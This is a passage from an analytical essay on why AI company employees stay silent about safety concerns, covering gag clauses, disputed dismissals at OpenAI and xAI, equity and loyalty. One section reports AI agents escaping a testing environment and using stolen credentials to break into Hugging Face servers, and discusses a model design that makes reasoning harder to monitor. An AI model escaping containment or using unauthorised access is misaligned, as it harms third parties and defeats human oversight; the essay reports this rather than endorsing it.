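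The survey also suggests how this happens. Competitors apparently did not recruit these workers any less or make them fewer offers. The workers turned the offers down, and many named their noncompete as an important reason, even in states where no court would have upheld it. Those who thought their employer was likely to sue were more likely to decline an offer, while their state's actual law made no clear difference.

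This is a survey, not an experiment, so the noncompetes may not explain all of the difference. Employers may give them to people who would have stayed longer anyway, and people do not always know why they turned down a job. In a later experiment, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr told some workers what the law in their state was. This changed what the workers believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable noncompete remained a factor for some. On that evidence, Google's announcement probably frees some former employees to speak but leaves others hesitant.

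Liguori made a related point in *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), telling Ette Media that the limits people perceive are not always the real ones. She meant it as encouragement, and so far there is no report that Google has sued her. But the noncompete research suggests that most people act on the limits they perceive.

The size of the effect on speech is less clear. A worker who ignores a noncompete usually gets a better job, while a critic gains little, so a small risk of a lawsuit should deter critics more easily. Noncompetes are also void in California regardless of what the employer wants, whereas Google has only said that it will not use its clause, so a former employee has more reason to worry.

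Other differences point the opposite way. Employees can't easily hide a new job from a former employer, but a critic can talk to a journalist anonymously, as the Post's two sources did. Suing a critic also attracts far more bad publicity than suing an engineer who has joined a rival, so employees may rightly think a lawsuit over criticism is unlikely. The research is good evidence that unenforced clauses can silence people, but it cannot show how many people at AI companies have been silenced this way.

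### What employers have good reason to protect

AI companies need confidentiality for more than their training methods and unfixed security flaws. Customers expect their data to stay private, and staff need to be able to argue frankly about an unfinished safety test without being quoted in the press. A company that could not rely on confidentiality might write less down and show its results to fewer people, so fewer employees could notice a problem.

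Ordinary NDAs serve all these purposes. Companies can also use noncompetes to protect recent secrets. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (April 2025) reported that DeepMind was keeping some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, with the most senior on full pay, and that Google defended this as standard. That restriction ends after a year, when much of what the person knows is out of date, whereas a lifetime ban on criticism applies however old the information is.

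A nondisparagement clause adds to an NDA mainly by covering opinions and public facts. Employers have some legitimate interest in restricting both. A company can reasonably ask people not to attack it publicly while they work there, at least on matters unrelated to safety, because outsiders may mistake their views for the company's and colleagues may stop trusting them. After a bitter dismissal, both sides may prefer to settle, and a mutual promise of silence can be part of a fair settlement. Former employees can also be wrong or vindictive. Spider's Web points out that criticising an employer does not make someone impartial, and that a critic may misjudge the risks or lack the full context.

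That last concern is a better reason to answer critics than to silence them. If a former employee misreads public facts, the company and other experts can examine the same facts and reply. If she tells lies that damage the company, it can sue for defamation. Such lawsuits are slow and expensive, which is one reason companies like to have a contract to fall back on, but the contract also stops true criticism.

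Criticism based on public facts discloses nothing confidential, so the usual arguments for restraint apply to it only weakly. A former researcher's opinion of her employer doesn't help anyone build a cyberattack. In practice, such criticism can still hint at private information. If the evaluator leaves her company and writes that its safeguards are poor, citing only public tests, readers will suspect that she has seen worse inside, and they may be right. But that hint gives attackers little they can use, and it gives a journalist or a regulator a reason to start asking questions.

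## What has happened to employees who raised safety concerns?

Nondisparagement clauses mostly threaten people who have already left an AI company. Current employees have a more immediate worry, that they will be fired for raising a concern. An employee who is fired loses her salary, unvested equity and access to the evidence on the same day. Since 2024, six people have lost jobs at OpenAI or xAI in four disputes that involved warnings or disagreements about safety. In the three OpenAI disputes, the company gave a different reason for the dismissal, which the employees rejected.

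### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly leaked.

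Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments stealing its most important secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he shared the memo with some members of the board. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so.

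The alleged leak concerned a separate document of ideas about preparing for very advanced AI. Aschenbrenner said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments in 2023, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that OpenAI's staff often shared safety ideas this way. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line revealed nothing that OpenAI had not already published.

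According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security. The details of the final conversation come only from Aschenbrenner, as thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* when the interview came out.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns and shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive and whether his memo affected the decision to fire him. Another possible motive is that OpenAI's leaders distrusted him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier.

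### An OpenAI executive and an xAI engineer

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February, and KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises the dispute. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

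She opposed the launch, and OpenAI dismissed her before it happened, giving a reason unrelated to the launch. Little else is established. An employer has to act on a well-founded discrimination complaint, even if the person accused has just lost an argument about a product, and it owes the complainant some privacy. But a company could also use a weak complaint to remove an inconvenient executive, and outsiders would see the same brief announcement in both cases.

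As far as is publicly known, the executive raised her objection only inside the company. If OpenAI did punish her for it, her case would do more than Aschenbrenner's to discourage colleagues from raising concerns, because arguing with other managers about a launch is one of the mildest forms of dissent and part of a safety executive's job.

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a dispute over warnings about Grok, its chatbot. Filing a complaint doesn't prove its allegations, and xAI can contest them in court. But a lawsuit can produce evidence that press statements don't. If the case goes far enough, the court can order xAI to hand over emails and personnel records, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Many employment cases settle first or move to private arbitration, in which case the public may never learn which side was right.

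### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

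Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR during this investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's programme for writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three had started a position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring before they joined the company. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People can check it for signs of bad behaviour, as long as the model still reasons in readable text.

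In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the "looping" design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, had raised security concerns. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and began an inquiry.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him, according to Constantin's *OpenAI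 whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation.

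| | Korbak | Wang | Balesni |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work at OpenAI** | Monitoring of chains of thought; contact for METR | Safety cases | Tests for misaligned behaviour; agreements between companies to keep models monitorable |
| **Reason the researcher reports hearing** | The way he communicated with METR | Her access to an executive's email | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| **The researcher's answer** | Talking to METR was his job | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

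A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking the Astra story and say they do not know who did. They argue that they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

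The letter is more restrained than their social media posts. Balesni posted that the dismissals were "pretextual" and that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues mainly argue that they followed the working norms of the time. OpenAI had never conducted an investigation like the Hugging Face one and was writing its policies as it went along. They say that if conduct that was normal one month can be grounds for dismissal the next, nobody at the company can tell what is allowed.

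If the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext, OpenAI wanted to get rid of inconvenient people, whereas if the norms had shifted, the company may have sincerely believed that they broke its rules but unfairly applied a stricter standard to things they had already done. Such a shift could easily happen at a company that has just had a serious leak. OpenAI had another reason to be nervous that autumn, because police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging one of its meeting rooms. Free Press Journal describes the suspect as an OpenAI engineer.

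OpenAI denied retaliating. In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the memo and includes a statement from OpenAI that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

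OpenAI gave no specifics about the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company did not link them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, but Korbak says that METR was the only reason he heard and that the company put nothing in writing. If nothing was put in writing, it will be harder to check later whether OpenAI's explanation has changed.

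Outside critics emphasized the timing of the dismissal. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, the company dismissed the person who had been METR's contact. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats this as a sign that OpenAI's promises of openness mean little.

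The sequence is weak evidence of retaliation, though it is embarrassing for OpenAI. The leak inquiry that followed the Astra article explains the date at least as well as retaliation does. A company that wanted to quietly punish someone for talking to evaluators would probably not have done it in the same week that it publicly promised to work with evaluators.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that the members wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. There seems to be no public report of a lawsuit by any of the three so far.

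The term "whistleblower" doesn't quite fit this case. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that their contact with outside groups was part of their work. By their account, they made no unauthorised disclosure. If OpenAI is right, they did pass on sensitive information, but whether that was harmful or warranted would depend on what they shared, for example a general warning that Astra would be harder to monitor or the details of its design.

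The three worked on safety, Korbak's job involved METR, and OpenAI dismissed them during or soon after a search for a leaker. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them was the leaker or gave Greenblatt anything confidential, or that OpenAI's leaders wanted to punish them for their views.

### Why retaliation and enforcement look alike

Suppose the evaluator who found the cyberattack problem talks to METR about it, and a month later her company dismisses her for mishandling confidential files. The company will give that reason whether it is true or a cover for retaliation, because companies do not announce that they punish people for raising safety concerns. She will deny misconduct if the company is retaliating, and quite possibly even if she did break a rule, since people who share something for good reasons rarely think of it as misconduct. A reader who thought the two explanations equally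 likely before these statements should still think so afterwards.

A dismissed employee's safety role is also weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Safety staff write frank memos, talk to outside experts and have strong views about what the public should know, so they have more opportunities than most employees to annoy executives, but also to break rules about sharing information. Even if companies never retaliated, they might dismiss a larger share of safety staff than of other engineers for leaking.

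An investigation can add to the confusion, because a company that examines someone's phone, accounts and email will often find some breach, even if that person had nothing to do with the original leak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were natural suspects after the Astra article, because they had argued publicly for readable reasoning and the article was about a model whose reasoning was less readable. Wang's account of the executive's inbox would fit a breach found by chance in this way, but it would also fit a search for an excuse.

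Disappearing messages are similarly ambiguous, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, but someone passing on secrets would use them too. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researcher can prove whether they contained a model's design. If an employer's rules require staff to keep work messages, it might reasonably see using disappearing ones as a breach of trust in itself, but OpenAI has not publicly said whether that was the problem.

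Sometimes both explanations are true. A company might forgive a well-liked engineer for sending a document to outsiders but dismiss a critic for the same thing. Aschenbrenner describes roughly this when he says he was dismissed rather than warned because of the memo. The best way to detect such selective enforcement is to compare the critic with colleagues who broke the same rule. For the October dismissals, that would mean finding out how many other OpenAI employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, which OpenAI could try to do but outsiders can't.

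In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, an employee who is dismissed after making a report protected by the whistleblower law has to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. Her employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can therefore win even if her employer had mixed motives, but she still needs evidence of what those motives were. Many safety concerns are also not about anything illegal, so the law may not protect employees who raise them.

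Companies can have good reasons for not publishing their evidence against an employee. If she leaked the design of an unreleased model, publishing the proof would leak it again. Detailed accusations could also lead to a defamation suit or expose colleagues who gave evidence in confidence. But a company with no good evidence would also benefit from staying silent. The employee's NDA, meanwhile, may stop her from publishing the document that would clear her. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues more broadly that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

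An independent reviewer could examine the company's rules, surviving messages and the record of similar cases without publishing them, then report whether the dismissal was consistent with how the company treats other employees. This would narrow the dispute considerably, though it would not reveal anyone's private motives. Minority-party members of Congress have requested some of the same information by letter, but they cannot force a company to answer.

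### Would the dismissals deter staff either way?

An OpenAI researcher who still works with METR has reason to be more cautious whether OpenAI punished the three for their contacts or dismissed them for breaking rules that were never clear. Either way, she could be dismissed too, so it is safer for her to answer fewer questions and leave the difficult conversations to somebody else.

Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening, and that their former coworkers at OpenAI have become afraid to speak. They may well be right, since they know many people there, but they also have an interest in saying so. There is no survey of OpenAI's staff to check their claim against.

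If the three did pass secret model designs to an outsider through private chats, OpenAI should want other employees to hesitate before doing the same. A clear rule could deter such leaks without much hindering safety work. For example, a company might let staff discuss test results with an approved evaluator on a recorded channel, but forbid them to discuss the architecture of unreleased models. If employees instead have to guess the rule from three unexplained dismissals, they will probably avoid useful conversations as well as dangerous ones.

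Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without admitting that it had treated anyone unfairly. Its statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns is less helpful, because employees who fear retaliation expect the company to give some other reason for dismissing them.

### Careers after dismissal

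After OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on the near future of AI, in June 2024. He then started an investment firm of the same name, which was managing more than $1.5 billion within about a year. Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed at the same time, later worked at Anthropic and became an assistant professor at New York University.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, hired Izmailov after it was publicly reported that OpenAI had fired him for leaking. His hiring is more useful evidence about blacklisting, in which employers agree or quietly understand that they will not hire someone, than Aschenbrenner's success. Aschenbrenner started his own firm, so he did not need an AI company to hire him.

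None of these cases has produced public evidence of a blacklist. Such evidence would be hard to find, though, because a company that rejects someone as a troublemaker will usually say that another candidate was a better fit. The record is also too thin to be reassuring. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni only two months ago, and there seems to be no public report of where any of them will work next. Little is known about how other employers have received the safety executive or the xAI engineer.

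The three researchers are probably in a stronger position than most people who lose a job this way. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their work is well known, and many people in their field sympathise with them. A junior engineer who faced the same accusation and had no publications might find it much harder to get another interview, especially for a job that involves confidential information. Researchers' bargaining power makes a large difference, and it varies with demand for their skills.

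Finding another job does not fully make up for losing the first. Someone who goes to a competitor may have to relocate, and can no longer see or fix the problem that worried her. Izmailov could continue in research but could no longer influence decisions inside OpenAI.

### The people who were never punished

These cases cannot show how often companies punish employees for raising concerns, because a dismissal makes news, but a researcher who complains to her manager, gets a fair hearing and goes back to work does not.

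In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and there is no report that the company dismissed people for signing. The letter from Congress mentions two OpenAI employees who told executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Constantin reports that executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This was a bad response to a serious warning, but it was not retaliation.

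The estimated risk of retaliation depends heavily on which employees are counted, because signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than going to the board alone. OpenAI dismissed five of the six people in these cases. Assuming all five dismissals were retaliation, the risk of dismissal would be a little over 1% if 400 OpenAI employees had raised a serious concern in some form, and 25% if only 20 had done something as provocative as writing to the board or working closely with outside investigators. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer, and both are too high if some of the dismissals were justified.

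The list also misses punishments that nobody reported. A manager can move a critic to a less interesting project, leave her out of meetings or give her a smaller equity grant, and she may never be sure why. Other critics may have left with severance agreements whose terms they must keep secret. Surveys of whole workforces, which researchers have done in other industries, can reveal both these unreported punishments and the people who spoke up without suffering for it.

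## Why do employees stay silent when nobody threatens them?

Even if the evaluator believes her company's promise never to punish anyone for raising a concern, she might tell nobody that the company's public summary misrepresented her test. If the news got out, her shares could lose value and her friends' work would look bad. She might also hope that staying trusted will help her get the safeguards fixed, or doubt that the problem is as serious as it seems.

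### Owning part of the company

An employee who owns equity in her company loses money if her disclosure lowers the company's value. The company can't cancel her equity in response if it doesn't know who she is, but anonymity doesn't prevent this loss. Laws against retaliation can't help her either, because nobody has retaliated.

Suppose the evaluator holds $3 million in vested shares and thinks going to the press has a one in five chance of causing a scandal that would cut the company's value by a quarter. Going to the press would then cost her $150,000 on average. If a confidential report to an agency has only a one in fifty chance of causing the same scandal, it would cost her $15,000 on average. Her shares therefore give her a much stronger reason to avoid the press than to avoid a confidential report.

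She can't easily avoid the loss by selling first. At a private company she has to wait for a tender offer, and at a public one, selling while she knows of a serious undisclosed problem could be illegal insider trading.

If an employee's disclosure lowered the company's share price, her colleagues would lose money too. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would have cost its employees nearly $440,000 each on average, based on the reported size of their holdings when the company listed. Someone willing to give up her own money for the public might still hesitate to make thousands of colleagues lose theirs.

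Most of the evidence on ownership comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options at 663 companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances, in 784 cases filed between 1996 and 2011. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. During the misreporting, the sued companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at companies not accused of misreporting, according to a summary by the lawyer Posner (2016). The sued companies' grants had averaged 2.17% before the misreporting began, and fell to 1.67% after it became public.

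Among the misreporting companies, those where an employee reported the fraud to a regulator or the media had granted options on 1.37% of their shares while it lasted, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did. Call and colleagues suggest that managers were using options to discourage whistleblowing. But options could have this effect even if managers granted them for ordinary reasons, since employees who hold more options have more to lose when the fraud comes out.

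In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), Rajgopal says that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing, but the study doesn't establish a claim that strong. Morris (2017) notes in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud* that employees blew the whistle at only about 10% of the companies, so the comparison depends on roughly 65 companies. The study also leaves out companies that were never caught.

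Other explanations are possible. Companies may grant more options when their staff are too optimistic about the business, and optimistic staff are less likely to suspect fraud. Fast-growing companies often pay in options to save cash, and ordinary employees may find it harder to spot fraud in their accounts. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called its evidence largely circumstantial and in several respects puzzling. Call and colleagues also use the word "circumstantial".

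At a company worth $5 billion with 5,000 employees, the gap between 2.44% and 1.37% comes to options on about $11,000 of shares per person, and an option is usually worth less than the share. It would be surprising if that alone kept many people quiet about fraud. If it did, the millions of dollars that some AI company employees hold should have a much larger effect.

In an experiment with 211 participants, described in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson varied whether participants' options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report a fraud than those with worthless ones. Among people who had longer to wait, those with worthless options were more willing to report it.

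Scheetz and colleagues think that people with something to lose wanted to stop the fraud before it did the company more damage. They also suggest that some participants planned to sell their stock before reporting. Half of the option holders in the study said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the chance.

Whether owning shares encourages silence probably depends on who the problem would hurt. If the evaluator expects weak safeguards to cause a disaster that ruins her company, she has a financial reason to warn the board now. But if the victims will be strangers whose computers get hacked, and nobody is likely to trace the attacks to the model, her shares only give her a reason to keep quiet.

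### Loyalty to friends and to a mission

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether people are less willing to report wrongdoing when they put loyalty above fairness. It reports five online studies, each with 83 to 157 participants.

In one experiment, 142 people wrote short essays arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report offences ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47. Most of the difference came from offences by people close to them. The averages were 4.65 and 3.96 when the offender was a friend, and 5.48 and 5.37 when the offender was a stranger, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the study with 151 people and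 presented the essay as a separate task to make its purpose less obvious, the overall averages were closer, at 4.67 and 4.30.

Another study asked 135 people to recall a time when someone they knew had done something wrong. Those who had reported the person said fairness had driven them more than loyalty (8.0 against 4.7 on a ten-point scale), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.6 against 4.5). People may misremember their motives, though, and loyalty is more pleasant to recall than fear.

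Only the last study measured what people did. The researchers showed 157 online workers sloppy work, supposedly by another worker, and asked whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. Workers who had just written about fairness judged the person more harshly than those who had written about loyalty (4.36 against 3.72 out of 7).

Reporting an anonymous online worker is very different from reporting one's employer. In an article for a general audience, Waytz and colleagues warned that a five-minute writing task will not make government contractors leak secrets. The effect of closeness seems more likely to carry over to AI companies. In all three studies that measured it, people were most willing to report strangers, followed by acquaintances, friends and family.

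AI safety research is a small field. People in it often know their counterparts at rival companies and outside evaluation groups, and some share houses. The evaluator probably knows who wrote the misleading summary, and they may have friends in common. If she goes to an agency, she could lose friends, a place to live and the people she would normally ask for advice, even if nobody threatens her.

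Loyalty can also improve her judgement. If a friend wrote the summary, she will probably talk to him first, and he may have an innocent explanation or agree to correct it. But if he refuses, their friendship doesn't justify leaving the public at risk.

Loyalty to a company's mission is harder to assess. Many people join an AI company because they think it is more careful than its competitors. The evaluator may believe that a scandal would help a less careful rival and leave the world worse off. If she is right, disclosure is not warranted, because that harm counts against it. But people find it easy to believe this about a company they like and partly own. She can check her reasoning by imagining that an evaluator at the rival has found the same problem there. If she would want that person to speak, she needs a reason why her own company is different.

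van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between two loyalties, and not just between loyalty and fairness. An employee can be loyal to her team or to a larger group that includes the public. AI companies that say they work for the benefit of humanity encourage the second kind of loyalty, and an employee who takes that seriously could see a disclosure as an act of loyalty to the mission. The same mission can therefore be a reason to speak or a reason to protect the company.

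### Keeping influence inside the company

If an evaluator discloses something, managers may stop telling her things simply because they no longer trust her to keep them private, and she would then have less influence over later decisions. Keeping that influence can be a good reason to stay silent, because a trusted evaluator might get a test repeated, a release delayed or a summary corrected without giving attackers any information. If she leaves, her replacement may not try to make such changes.

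Nathan Labenz took part in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 before its release. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says he thought the testing project was inadequate and the early safety measures ineffective. After consulting friends in the AI safety community, he took his concerns to the board. He says OpenAI dismissed him from the project for this, so he lost his access even though he had raised his concerns inside the company.

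Waiting makes the most sense when an employee is waiting for a particular decision. Suppose the evaluator thinks that reporting to an agency today has a 50% chance of getting the safeguards fixed. The company will review them in March, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of persuading it to fix them then. If it refuses, she can still report, but the evidence will be older and her chance of success will have fallen to 40%. Waiting until March and then reporting if necessary gives her a 52% chance (20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%). That is slightly better than reporting today, provided that she would actually report in March.

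If the company refuses in March, she learns that she has less influence than she thought. She might now estimate a 5% chance of persuading it at the next review and, if that failed, a 30% chance that a report would succeed. Waiting again would then give her about a 34% chance of success overall, compared with 40% if she reported immediately. These figures leave out anyone harmed while she waits, which is a reason to report sooner, and whatever else she could achieve by keeping her job, which is a reason to wait.

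She can make the same argument for waiting at every review, and if she always accepts it, she will never disclose anything, however bad the problem gets. AI companies always have a more capable model on the way, so the next decision will usually seem more important than the current one. The longer she stays, the more senior she becomes and the more influence she would give up by speaking. Her equity vests while she waits, which makes the argument more attractive than it should be.

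An employee's case for staying silent to protect her influence therefore depends partly on what that influence has achieved so far. When the two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, the executives replied that testing had to move fast. Someone who gets that answer should expect less from raising the point again. An employee who stays but never raises the problem internally has an even weaker case, since she isn't using the influence she is protecting.

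The argument is also weaker against confidential reports than against public ones. If an agency can investigate the misreported test without revealing its source, the evaluator may keep both her job and her colleagues' trust. But if only three people at the company saw the results, managers may guess who the source was.

### Not knowing whether the concern is serious

An employee may also keep quiet because she doesn't know what her evidence means. For example, an evaluator who has seen a model plan a cyberattack may not know whether another team has built a monitor that would catch it. She may not be able to find out, because large companies divide up their work and often restrict information about new models.

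She may also misread her colleagues. If others who saw the results seem calm, she may conclude that they know something she doesn't, and they may be concluding the same about her. Each of them may also be waiting for someone else to act. Concern about status can make the misreading worse. An interview that Qureshi summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which gives people a reason to seem less worried than they are. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter calling for slower development, probably corrected some such misreadings, because anyone at OpenAI could see that hundreds of colleagues had signed it. But it dealt with a general worry that people could discuss openly. Staff who know about a misreported test can't use a public letter to find one another without disclosing the misreporting.

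Finally, she may not know where to take a concern, and asking can be awkward because it may suggest that she has misconduct to report. One insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports such employees, that it felt uncomfortable to ask directly about the company's whistleblowing procedures.

AIWI has done more than anyone else to document these doubts, but it has published little evidence. Its founder, Karl Koch, told The Cognitive Revolution that its 2024 research included conversations with 170 governance researchers and "some insiders". So most of what it heard came from people outside the companies, who may have been guessing about why employees stay silent.

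AIWI also surveyed employees of leading AI companies. Labenz, who has donated to the group and volunteered for it, listed some of the results when he introduced the interview:

- Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.
- About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.
- None was confident that regulators would understand their concerns, let alone act on them effectively.
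- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

He gave no sample size with these figures, which matters a lot, especially for the unanimous answer. If 20 randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence in regulators, as many as 14% of the workforce could still have had it (at the 95% confidence level). The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people who answer a survey from a whistleblower support group may be unusually worried or unusually interested in the subject. Still, many employees probably don't know their company's policy, because at the time OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published one.

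In 2026 AIWI began a larger, anonymous survey with Coventry University that may produce better figures. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking and which channels they know about. To screen out impostors, it also includes questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published any results yet. Participation is still voluntary, so the survey will be better at showing which obstacles employees face than how common each one is.

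*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), a press article from October, reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The figure comes from a survey that Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, published on its own blog. It is unclear how many people the agency asked or how it found them, and "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked for a leading AI company.

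Even with a good sample, the 82% would not measure underdisclosure. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who let a slightly exaggerated sales figure pass would count toward the 82%. Speaking up in a meeting also usually isn't disclosure. The most common reasons respondents gave were fear of being blacklisted (42%) and fear of losing equity or vesting (40%), so the survey is better evidence about perceived threats than about silence without them.

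For some employees, workplace culture may be a bigger obstacle than doubt. Researchers at the University of Manchester concluded that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture stops them from acting, and they plan to test this in a larger survey. If they are right, training employees to spot problems will achieve little by itself.

### When silence is good judgement

Doubt is often a good reason to say nothing yet. If the evaluator checks and learns that another team's monitor reliably blocks the attack, she may rightly decide that she has nothing to report about the safeguards. The misleading summary would still be a problem, but a smaller one. She could reasonably do no more than ask her manager to correct it, and the public would have lost very little.

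Doubt is a worse reason for silence if an employee could resolve it and doesn't try. She could rerun the test, ask the monitoring team what it covers, or describe the problem in general terms to an outside expert. AIWI's Third Opinion service, launched in late 2024, is meant to help with the last of these by finding independent experts who answer an insider's questions anonymously. She doesn't have to share confidential information or say where she works. An expert who can't see the test results may only be able to answer generally, but that could be enough for her to judge whether she has found something unusual.

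She also does not need to be certain. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the safeguards are as weak as they look, and such weakness could lead to devastating cyberattacks, it may well be worth reporting her concern confidentially to someone who can check it. A 30% chance would not justify giving the jailbreak to a newspaper, however.

An employee's motives do not determine whether her silence harms anyone. If she keeps quiet only because her shares vest next month, but her concern is mistaken, the public loses nothing, although she would presumably have kept quiet about a real danger too. Another employee might investigate carefully and wrongly conclude, in good faith, that there is no problem. If nobody else speaks, her silence is underdisclosure, even though she did little wrong.

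If researchers ask employees only whether they have kept quiet, they can't tell these cases apart. Suppose 100 employees each have a different concern, 82 of them say nothing, and 60 of the concerns are weak. Between 22 and 40 serious concerns would then go unraised, depending on how many of the 18 people who spoke up had serious ones. To narrow that range, researchers would have to ask what each person saw, what they did to check it, and whether they later found out they had been right.

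## How much do retaliation and gag clauses reduce reporting?

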